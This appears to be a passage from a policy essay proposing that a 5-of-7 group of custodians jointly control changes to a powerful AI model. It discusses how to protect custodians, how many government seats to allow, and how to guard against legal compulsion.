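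Giving seven custodians this power also makes them new targets for spies, thieves and blackmailers, so the company owes them protection, secure devices and perhaps secrecy about their names. But each is a less attractive target than any of the fourteen people who could previously act alone, because an attacker who corrupts one custodian still needs two more. Each additional approach also gives someone a chance to report the attacker. These advantages depend on the attacker having to approach custodians separately, which is another reason to avoid giving them the same employer and equipment.

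The hardest objection is that a government with a custodian seat could use it to take control of the model. In a 5-of-7 scheme, one government custodian cannot act alone or block the other six. Three could block any action, because only four others would remain. The number of government seats therefore determines whether the government can veto the company's decisions, and the two should agree on that number openly.

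Limiting the number of seats doesn't stop a government from passing a law or obtaining a court order that compels the other custodians to sign. Having custodians in several countries would make this harder, but might conflict with rules on exporting AI technology. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing information about powerful models with executive branch officials, legislators from all the major parties, and independent experts. If those people also received the notices of rule changes, political opponents would at least find out if a president ordered a company to replace its custodians.
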